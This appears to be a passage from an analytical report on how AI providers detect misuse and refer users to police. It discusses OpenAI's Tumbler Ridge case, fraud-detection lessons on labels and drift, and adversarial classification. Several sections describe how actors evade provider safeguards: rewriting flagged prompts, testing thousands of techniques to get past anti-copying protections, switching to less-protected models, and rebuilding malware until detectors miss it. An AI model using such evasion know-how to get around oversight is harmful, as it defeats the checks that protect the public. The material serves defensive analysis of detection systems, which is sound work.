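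Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (2026) that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to involve the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral to the police.

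Employees disagreed about the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of OpenAI, reports that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed staff considered a referral.

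British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the safety staff. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI defended itself partly by pointing to the harm false alarms can do. Edelson cites a statement in which the company said that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. That harm is real but small compared with eight deaths, so it can justify a high threshold only if attacks are extremely rare among the people OpenAI would refer.

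OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that the company began consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before the letter. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user planning imminent violence does not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

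Someone who names a victim, a weapon and a date is much more likely to attack than someone who only writes about violence. But many attackers will never tell a chatbot all three, so a rule that requires all three will miss them. Looser criteria should catch more attackers, but police will also visit more people who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its staged detection process as of April. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it with the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass the case on. A small number of cases are investigated further, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police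 visit that has already happened.

The deaths alone don't show that OpenAI's threshold was wrong, though it may have been. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year produced evidence like that in the June 2025 case, and one of their owners carried out an attack. The probability for each account would be 0.05%, far below the illustrative threshold of 2%, and a rule that caught the attacker would also have sent police to 1,999 other people. If there were only 20 such accounts, the probability would be 5%. OpenAI should then have referred all 20, and deciding not to would have been wrong even if nobody had been hurt.

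Judging the threshold therefore requires knowing how many other accounts looked similar and what their owners did, which OpenAI has not published. The public learned about one account because its owner killed people, and nobody looks back at similar accounts whose owners did nothing violent.

OpenAI made another mistake, unrelated to the threshold. It has a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, yet it discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to reassess the automated detectors' thresholds periodically.

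Later figures don't show how well the new criteria work. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, but it did not say how this compared with earlier quarters or how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports about two cases.

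One case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) interviews experts who also raised concerns about the limits of such evidence and stressed that the full conversation should be examined.

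The farmer did not kill his son, but that doesn't prove the referral was right, just as the deaths in Tumbler Ridge don't prove OpenAI's earlier decision was wrong. The arrest may have saved the boy, or the man may never have intended to act. If he was innocent, the referral did him far more harm than the distress of an unexpected visit. If a wrongful referral were ten times as harmful, the threshold in the earlier calculation would rise from about 2% to about 17%.

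OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing how many accounts it investigated or how many of its referrals the police found credible, and it would have to publish both figures to show whether its threshold is reasonable.

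## Missing labels and drift: lessons from fraud detection

OpenAI can't easily learn whether a referral to the police was right, or whether an account it left alone belonged to someone dangerous. Banks that look for card fraud have far more labels than AI providers, because customers complain about purchases they didn't make. Banks can use those complaints to train the next detector, although many labels arrive late and some never arrive.

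### How a card-fraud detector learns

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes the basic tool, a suspicion score. A program scores a transaction by comparing it with the customer's usual behaviour or with known frauds, and investigators start with the highest scores. Many people spend so steadily that a graph of their running total is almost a straight line, and a sudden change in its slope is worth checking. Programs that learn from labelled examples of fraud can find only the types of fraud that have happened before. Other programs need no labels and look for anything unusual.

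*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that a payment company uses every day. The card terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules block the most obvious frauds. Hand-written rules and a classifier then score the transactions that went through. Investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards and ask whether they made the purchases. The answers are reliable and come quickly, but investigators only have time to check a small number of cards, set at 100 a day in most of the paper's tests.

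Most other labels come much later. Some customers report a fraud when they read their statement. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, such as a month, the system records it as genuine. A fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data as an example of honest spending, and Bolton and Hand point out that the bank may never know how often this happens.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of combining the quick labels with the slow ones on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders. About 0.2% of the purchases, or roughly 170,000, were fraudulent. The results below are for the larger of two datasets, from 2014–15, with the slow labels delayed by one week. As before, the AUC measures how well a classifier ranks all the transactions.

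| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, in a single classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers with averaged scores | 37 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every recent transaction (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

Keeping the two sets of labels separate caught about 50% more fraudulent cards than mixing them, because millions of slow labels outnumber the few quick ones. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was good at picking the top 100 cards but the worst at ranking transactions in general, because it had seen few cards that didn't look suspicious. The table also gives a rough estimate of the delay's effect. With complete labels a week earlier, a classifier found 30 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 25.

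### Three kinds of drift

A week matters because the data drift. Let x stand for an account's features, such as its number of requests. The inputs drift when P(x) changes, the base rate of misuse drifts when P(misuse) changes, and the features of misusing accounts drift when P(x | misuse) changes.

On an AI service, the inputs drift when customers replace chat with automated agents. Innocent accounts start sending hundreds of requests an hour through the night, and a detector trained on people typing may flag many of them. The base rate of misuse drifts when a new model draws new users. A model that is unusually good at chemistry will attract chemists, but perhaps also a larger share of people who want to make illegal drugs. Misuse can also change form even if nobody is trying to avoid detection. Before Claude could operate a computer, someone running a click farm might have asked it for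 a script. Afterwards, the same fraud could appear as a long series of ordinary clicks.

These changes affect a detector very differently. The earlier example had 10 million accounts, 100 misusers, and a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Change | Misusers flagged | Misusers missed | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
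| A tenth of innocent accounts become agents, with a false-positive rate of 1% | 95 | 5 | about 19,000 | 0.5% |
| The number of misusers doubles | 190 | 10 | about 10,000 | 1.9% |
| Misuse changes form, and sensitivity falls to 50% | 50 | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |

Precision falls to 0.5% both when agents arrive and when misuse changes form, but the detector misses half the misusers only in the second case. The provider would easily notice the agents' arrival because it nearly doubles the number of alerts. When misuse changes form, alerts fall only from 10,095 to about 10,050, which the provider would probably overlook.

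Gradual drift did surprisingly little damage to a card-fraud classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues never retrained. Over the ten months of the 2014–15 data, it found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checked, while a classifier retrained every day on slow labels, which arrived after 15 days, found 24. The gap was wider in the 2013 data, at 20 against 24. The researchers also joined non-consecutive months to imitate a sudden change. The classifier that relied on slow labels then lost 12.5% of its precision on average, while the one that also used investigators' labels lost 7.7%.

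AI usage probably drifts faster than card spending, since providers replace their models every few months and each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Retraining the misuse detector frequently should help, but only if the new labels include the new kinds of misuse.

### A detector that chooses its own labels

Investigators mostly look at cases the detector has flagged, so the other cases often go unlabeled. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Judges' past decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can study, and the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants.

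Suppose an AI provider has 100,000 accounts. One hundred are used to write phishing messages, and another hundred to produce covert propaganda that looks like bulk translation. The provider's detector can identify phishing but has never flagged the propaganda.

| | Phishing | Propaganda | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 100 | 99,800 |
| Flagged in the first month | 80 | 0 | 80 |
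| Flagged after retraining | 95 | 0 | 65 |

Investigators label the 160 flagged accounts correctly, and the provider treats all the others as innocent. Suppose 1,000 accounts do bulk translation and one in ten of them is misusing the model. All 1,000 appear as innocent in the training data, so the new classifier learns that bulk translation is a sign of innocence.

The detector catches only 47.5% of the 200 misusers, though it appears to have improved because its precision has risen from 50% to 59%. If the number of propagandists tripled, its true sensitivity would fall to about 24% without any change in the provider's records.

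When Anthropic feeds its investigators' findings back into its classifiers, those classifiers should get better at finding the kinds of misuse that investigators already see. Blocking a request creates another gap, because the provider never learns what the user would have done with the answer.

Statisticians have a standard correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives more weight to the kinds of case that were less likely to be checked. The weight for a case with features x and label y is

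w = P(checked) / P(checked | x, y)

If investigators check 10% of accounts overall but only 1% of a certain kind, the correction counts each labelled account of that kind ten times. But if they never check such accounts, there are no labelled accounts of that kind to weight, so the correction can't recover the propaganda.

The correction can also do harm when the sample isn't empty. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the classifier trained on investigators' labels, and the number of fraudulent cards per 100 checked fell from 32 to 26. The transactions most likely to be fraud were also the most likely to be checked, so they got the least weight. The correction worked when the researchers drew the labelled transactions at random from those above €500. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such methods often fail on selective labels even when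 the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

### Misuse without a complaint

A cardholder knows whether a purchase was theirs and usually has no reason to lie about it, whereas in a case of suspected AI misuse, the person who knows the truth is usually the suspect.

Some AI misuse has a victim who will complain. The owner of a stolen API key may notice an unexpected bill, much as a cardholder notices a strange purchase. But a planned weapon has not hurt anyone yet, and the readers of a successful covert campaign don't know they have been deceived. If a provider bans an actor early, it may never find out what they would have done. Card researchers had about 170,000 frauds to learn from, while Anthropic published only five biological cases, and the intent was unresolved in all of them.

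Money laundering is a closer parallel to AI misuse than card fraud is. Bolton and Hand note that it can take years to definitively identify a transfer as laundering, and that even then investigators won't trace all the related transfers. A single transfer seldom looks criminal by itself, and the bank may have no loss to alert it. Bolton and Hand also mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. If that is true, a detector trained on the labelled cases would learn to recognise incompetent laundering.

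US banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. They filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

### How many reports are useful?

Nobody knows exactly what share of banks' suspicious-activity reports are useful to law enforcement. The best-known figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study of 19 large US banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The true share of useful reports may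 be higher, because the institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and because the police can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it.

European figures are similarly discouraging. BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017) cites a finding by the police agency Europol that banks flagged almost a million transactions in 2014. The fact that a report was investigated also doesn't show that it was right.

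FinCEN's own statistics look better because they start from investigations instead of reports. Of the investigations that the criminal branch of the IRS, the US tax agency, opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6% had at least one bank filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. These filings include routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000 as well as suspicious-activity reports.

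Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the reporting system fails because it leads to so few investigations. The 275 is an estimate that assumes the IRS opened about as many investigations as in earlier years, and it appears to count only those that began with a suspicious-activity report. Comparing it with all 28.7 million filings is unfair, because most were routine cash reports. There were 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, which works out to about one investigation for every 17,500. Even that ratio understates the reports' value, since the IRS is only one of many agencies that use them. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to bank filings that year, though FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a filing.

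Anthony's distinction between starting an investigation and helping with one is still useful. Bank filings seem to be much better for learning about people investigators already suspect than for finding new suspects. The same may well be true of stored conversations with an AI model.

Banks have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports are useful, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete government-wide data on the results of investigations. FinCEN had surveyed the agencies about their satisfaction, but only 2% to 10% responded. In March 2025 the tax investigators announced a programme to give banks feedback on their reports, according to the IRS (2026). An AI provider that refers users to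 the police will need similar feedback if it wants to use its referrals as labels.

### Penalties for missing a case

The US government can fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer, so banks have a good reason to report customers on weak evidence. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that when fines are too high, banks start reporting transactions they barely suspect, which makes their reports less informative.

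A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and a bank's check is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a transfer that looks suspicious has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks normal has a 0.11% chance. A report costs the bank $50. If it doesn't report a laundering transfer, there is a 10% chance that the government discovers the crime and fines it. Reporting is then worthwhile if

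chance of laundering × 10% × fine > $50

The bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious if the fine is between $6,000 and about $446,000, but it reports every transfer if the fine is higher. The government then learns nothing from the reports, because it already knew that each transfer had a 1% chance of being laundering.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a false alarm costs the bank something. In the decade before the paper, US fines and reports both increased while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the theory, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons.

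Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't have to ruin their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors look at how a bank monitors its customers, so the bank can't satisfy them just by reporting more people.

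AI companies may soon face the same incentives. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a user the company did not report. OpenAI makes only about 200 referrals to the police a quarter, but a company that risks huge damages for missing an attacker and almost nothing for a wrongful referral has good reason to refer more people.

### Better labels and what they cost

The most direct way to find a blind spot is to investigate some accounts at random, regardless of their scores. In the earlier example, a provider would need to review nearly 3,000 unflagged accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one propagandist. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 1,000 hours, and almost all the people whose conversations the reviewers read would be innocent. If the provider had some reason to focus on accounts doing bulk translation, reviewing 29 of them would give the same chance.

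Random review is impractical for finding the rarest misuse. With five undetected misusers among 10 million accounts, the provider would have to review about 4.5 million accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It also can't review conversations it has not kept, so customers with zero data retention would be missing from the sample.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider random checks unrealistic even for card fraud. Investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that looked genuine, because every such check takes time away from a suspicious one. Checking ten random transactions a day would turn up a fraud about once every 50 days, whereas ten suspicious cards might include three or four fraudulent ones. But a bank that never makes random checks gives up the chance to discover new kinds of fraud. A reasonable compromise for an AI provider is to check every kind of account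 occasionally and the more suspicious kinds more often. If the provider records the probability of each check, it can use the weighting correction properly.

A provider can also wait for late verdicts and test its detectors against them. This takes little staff time, but the provider has to keep the scores and features from the original decision. The Tumbler Ridge attack took place eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account, and a provider that deletes everything after 30 days could not test its detector against such a case. The detector has probably also changed by the time a late verdict arrives, so the result may apply only to an older version. The periodic reassessments that OpenAI has promised will be most informative if they use outcomes that arrived after the original decisions.

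Investigators can also run two detectors in parallel and review the cases on which they disagree. Anthropic did something like this when it compared its classifiers with Claude's ratings in Clio. A second detector takes computing power and gives reviewers more to read. It helps much less if both detectors learned from the same labels, since they will tend to miss the same cases. Bolton and Hand's methods for finding unusual accounts don't need labels, so they could reveal a kind of misuse that investigators have never seen, though most unusual accounts will be innocent.

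Tips from outsiders, like those that led Anthropic to some of the influence operations it found, provide labels that don't depend on the provider's own classifiers. But outsiders can report only what they can see, so tips are much more likely to expose a propaganda network than someone working alone on a weapon.

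## How the people being watched adapt

The drift described so far would happen even if nobody knew about the detector. But people who keep losing their accounts will try to work out why and change whatever gave them away.

Suppose 60% of accounts that are copying a model send the same long prompt, and 0.1% of other accounts send it too. The prompt's likelihood ratio is 600. The provider starts banning accounts that send it, so most people running the copying accounts rewrite it. Soon only 1% of copying accounts still send the original, and the ratio falls to 10. Innocent accounts still send it at the same rate, so the provider gets as many false alarms as before but very few correct ones.

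Methods for handling ordinary drift don't solve the problem of users adapting to detection. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that these methods allow for data that changes over time, but not in response to the classifier.

### A spam filter and its opponent

Dalvi and colleagues treat detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier is a common type of spam filter that gives each word a score:

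score = ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The filter adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. If a message is 5 points over the threshold, the spammer looks for the easiest changes that would remove those 5 points, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth the effort.

The filter's designer can then work out how the spammer would disguise each message. When a harmless-looking message arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as it, and counts the total as evidence of spam.

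Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms.

| Filter | Spammer's response | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
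| Ordinary | Uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved | Uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add words. The improved filter did about as well as if the spammer had never adapted, but it was given exact information about how the spammer would respond. The spammer also knew every score in the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

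Over repeated rounds, the spammer and the filter never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer added innocent words to its messages, and those words then became signs of spam. Once the spammer stopped using them, they looked innocent again, so it reused them in a later round.

Actors trying to evade a detector have to discover what it reacts to, and they can do this by trial and error. Anthropic describes an AI company that tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get past Anthropic's protections against copying. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Keeping a detector secret therefore slows actors down but doesn't stop them, though thousands of failed attempts are themselves a sign of misuse.

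### Signals that are expensive to fake

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study a similar game with a public classifier. A player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant may change some features before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change features x into y only if the cost c(x, y) is less than 2.

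Their example is a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that no one will read. Suppose the school wants families that originally had at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to get a place. The school can require 150, which only families that started with at least 100 can reach.

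The rule is now accurate, but an honest family with 100 books has to buy 50 that it doesn't want. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average cost of getting accepted among people who deserve to be. An AI provider that tightens its detector creates a similar burden for innocent users, who may have to verify their identity or explain their work. If the detector is secret, they can't prepare for it, and some will lose access.

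A provider can reduce both problems by relying on signals that misusers would find difficult or unprofitable to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily change a review's length, but would lose money by removing a web link and would struggle to gain followers. A classifier designed around these assumptions beat a standard one even when the simulated spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions were partly wrong. The assumptions were rough guesses, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular choice of signals.

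In an invented example, an AI provider uses two detectors to find copying operations, and each flags any operation that scores 8 points or more.

| Signal | Cost of removing it | Points in detector A | Points in detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording in every prompt | $100 | 6 | 1 |
| Requests sent at the same moments | $2,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Shared payment cards | $15,000 | 2 | 5 |
| More use than one person needs | $30,000 | 1 | 4 |

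An operation with all four signals scores 12 on either detector. It can escape detector A by changing its wording, which costs $100 and lowers its score there to 6. To escape detector B, it has to lose at least 5 points, and the cheapest way to do that is to stop sharing cards, which costs $15,000.

A test on old data can lead a provider to choose the wrong detector. Suppose that in such a test, detector A found 90 of 100 operations and detector B found 70, because some operations never shared cards. Once operators learn how the detectors work, all 90 will pay the $100 it takes to escape A. If only 14 of the 70 stand to gain more than the $15,000 it takes to escape B, the other 56 will give up or get caught.

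The signals that last longest tend to be those an actor can't remove without giving up the purpose of the misuse. As Dalvi and colleagues note, a spammer won't edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A company copying a model can change its prompts and payment cards, but it still needs a huge number of the model's answers.

Customers can also lower the cost by sharing it. If 30 of them use a relay that has paid the $15,000, each pays $500. AI may also make adaptation easier. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that this shifts the burden back onto defenders. The group was evading antivirus tools rather than an AI provider's detectors, but the same approach could work against any detector that relies on signals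 software can change.

There is no general theoretical guarantee that a provider can keep up with people who adapt to being watched. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a classification problem that is learnable from examples can stop being learnable when people respond strategically, even if the costs of changing features are very simple.

### Which Goodhart's law?

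People often summarise this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all of them can affect a misuse detector:

- Regressional: the accounts with the highest scores are there partly by chance, so their true risk is usually lower than their scores suggest.
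- Extremal: a relationship found in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Heavy use may be suspicious up to a point, but the very heaviest users may be large companies.
- Causal: the provider's own action breaks the link. If staff raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, the number of alerts no longer tracks misuse.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals changes the signal, as the spammer does.

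When a detector gets worse, a provider shouldn't assume that actors have adapted, because only the adversarial kind requires an opponent. More data can help with the extremal kind, but an adversary will respond to whatever the provider learns from that data.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A detector that looks for a prompt actors have stopped using is merely useless. But if a provider monitors accounts with clean records less closely, and actors work hard to build clean records, the measure is harmful because it directs investigators away from the people they most need to find.

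### Back within days, or on another model

Banned actors often return. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days, and Alibaba's copying campaign moved to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), online scammers also often try to restart after a ban while changing parts of their behaviour. One group had ChatGPT remove the long dashes that many people associate with AI writing, a change that takes almost no effort.

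Other actors move to a different model. The bird flu researcher stayed on Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked the work. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models less protected.

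Some actors can do without the provider altogether. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. According to OpenAI, reports by the user who had asked for that help also described running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on local machines. Yet the operations against American data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT even though alternatives existed, and OpenAI could not determine why.

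Safeguards are still useful even if actors can get around them. Setting up new accounts takes time and money, and some actors will decide the misuse isn't worth it. A weaker model also gives less help, as Anthropic judged in the bird flu case. An actor who returns after a ban may reveal more. Anthropic learned from the chikungunya platform's activity after the ban that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

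How much it helps to push an actor off a model depends on where they go next. A virologist who moves from a strong model to a weak one gets less help. Moving Zhipu from Fable to another company's best model protects Fable, but may do little to stop the copying. Pushing actors onto weaker models will also help less as those models improve.

### What does a fall in alerts mean?

Suppose a provider tightens its biology safeguards and alerts fall from 60 a week to 20. Some actors may have given up (deterrence), moved to another model (displacement), or continued in a way the detector misses (evasion). After the bans, for example, the chikungunya platform's developers changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Those requests never reach Claude and can't trigger its classifier, so alerts can fall even if the research continues.

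To tell the explanations apart, the provider needs evidence that doesn't come from the same detector:

| Evidence | Deterrence | Displacement | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged accounts with links to banned ones | Little misuse | Little misuse | Misuse continues |
| Alerts at other providers | No increase | May increase | No increase |
| Complaints from victims, or public posts by the operation | Fall | Continue | Continue |
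| Public text that matches the provider's own output | Falls | Falls | Continues |

No single row of the table is enough. For example, if an actor moves to a model on their own computer, no other provider will see an increase. The methods in the last two rows work best for scams and propaganda, which leave public traces, while a laboratory may leave none for years.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same actor. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation called Stop News in 2024. The operation later returned to ChatGPT for text, so the ban had not deterred it. It apparently made videos with other companies' tools, which suggests some displacement. It also produced far fewer images with ChatGPT than before.

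A provider could also run a second detector without acting on its alerts. People misusing the model would get no refusals or bans that reveal what it detects, so its counts should be more stable. But the provider would have to let the misuse it detects continue, which might be acceptable for a few days of spam but not for help with a weapon.

### The careless get caught

Some actors make detection easy. OpenAI reported that workers in one Cambodian scam operation gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. A careful actor would not do this, so the cases investigators label as misuse probably over-represent incompetent actors, as labelled cases of money laundering do.

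Suppose 100 actors misuse a model, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. A detector catches 75% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, so the provider bans 60 careless actors and one careful one. Careful actors are 20% of those misusing the model but less than 2% of those banned, so a detector trained on the bans will mostly learn to recognise careless misuse.

If the banned actors stay away, 20 careless and 19 careful ones remain. The same detector would catch about 16 of these 39. Its sensitivity would fall from 61% to 41% even though no actor had changed their behaviour, and a provider could mistake the drop for evasion.

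Catching careless actors is still worthwhile. One French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report left passwords and the address of their own server inside a victim's systems. They had also searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details and used the results to break into companies. Anthropic argues that AI now lets individuals run attacks that recently required many skilled people, so a careless actor can do much more damage than before.

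A provider can check for this bias by recording how each case was discovered. If a detector finds most of the actors who gave themselves away but few of those whom outsiders reported, the estimate of its overall sensitivity is probably too high.

### Whether to publish what gave them away

When a provider publishes the signs of an operation, other companies can look for them, but so can the people running the operation. OpenAI says it publishes its findings so that the industry and the public can better identify and avoid threats. Anthropic hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns and help governments understand new threats.

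OpenAI cites a finding by the French agency VIGINUM that the Stop News operation's use of AI-generated images dropped drastically after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. The operators may have read the reports and abandoned a habit that identified them. But OpenAI had also banned their accounts, so the timing doesn't prove that publication caused the change. If it did, publication deprived the operation of a useful tool but also removed a signal that was useful to investigators.

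Anthropic publishes some details and keeps others private. For the dating-app network, it published web domains, a server address and app names, and described how the apps evaded store reviews. It didn't publish the identities of the apps' publishers, but gave them directly to Apple and Google, which can remove the apps. This seems sensible. Publishing a domain carries little risk, because an operator who has just lost every account already knows that someone is watching. It also lets others block the operation until the operator replaces the domain. Describing Anthropic's own detector would be riskier, because it would help every other operator too and could remain useful to them for much longer.

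Private sharing is also the most direct way to counter displacement. If a second company knows what a banned actor was doing, the actor can't start there with a clean record. OpenAI says that Anthropic's public reporting helped it link an operation on Claude to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Neither company could have made that link from its own records alone.

Sharing between companies also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a researcher and the others copy the decision, the researcher loses access to all of the companies' models at once, and the matching bans may look like independent confirmation. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and its weaknesses along with the decision, so that each can investigate before it acts.

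## What counts of detected misuse measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the page that replaced it, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
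| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Misuse of Claude may well have grown, but it is unlikely to have fallen by a third and then risen sixteenfold within a year. Leaving aside mistaken bans, the number of bans is a product:

bans = misusing accounts × share that detectors flag × share of those that investigators confirm and ban

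Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model, the detectors flag half of them, and investigators have time to confirm and ban 40% of those. The provider bans 200 accounts. Six months later only 800 accounts misuse the model, but the detectors now flag 75% of them, and a bigger team has time to confirm and ban 60% of those. The provider now bans 360 accounts, 80% more than before, even though 20% fewer accounts are misusing the model.

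The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of actors. Alibaba's first pool alone would add nearly 5,000 bans to the total. The reasons for bans may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also cited its terms of service and its rule on supported regions. Perhaps only the wording changed, but the later totals measure something different from the earlier ones if they include more people who merely connected from an unsupported region.

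Some of the extra bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026 (11% of appeals), up from 1,700 (3%) in the previous half-year. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would be mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people banned by mistake have more reason to appeal than people who open accounts in bulk.

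### The 832 hacking accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, extracted the techniques the summary described, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. This produced 13,873 observations. A shorter Anthropic article, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware.

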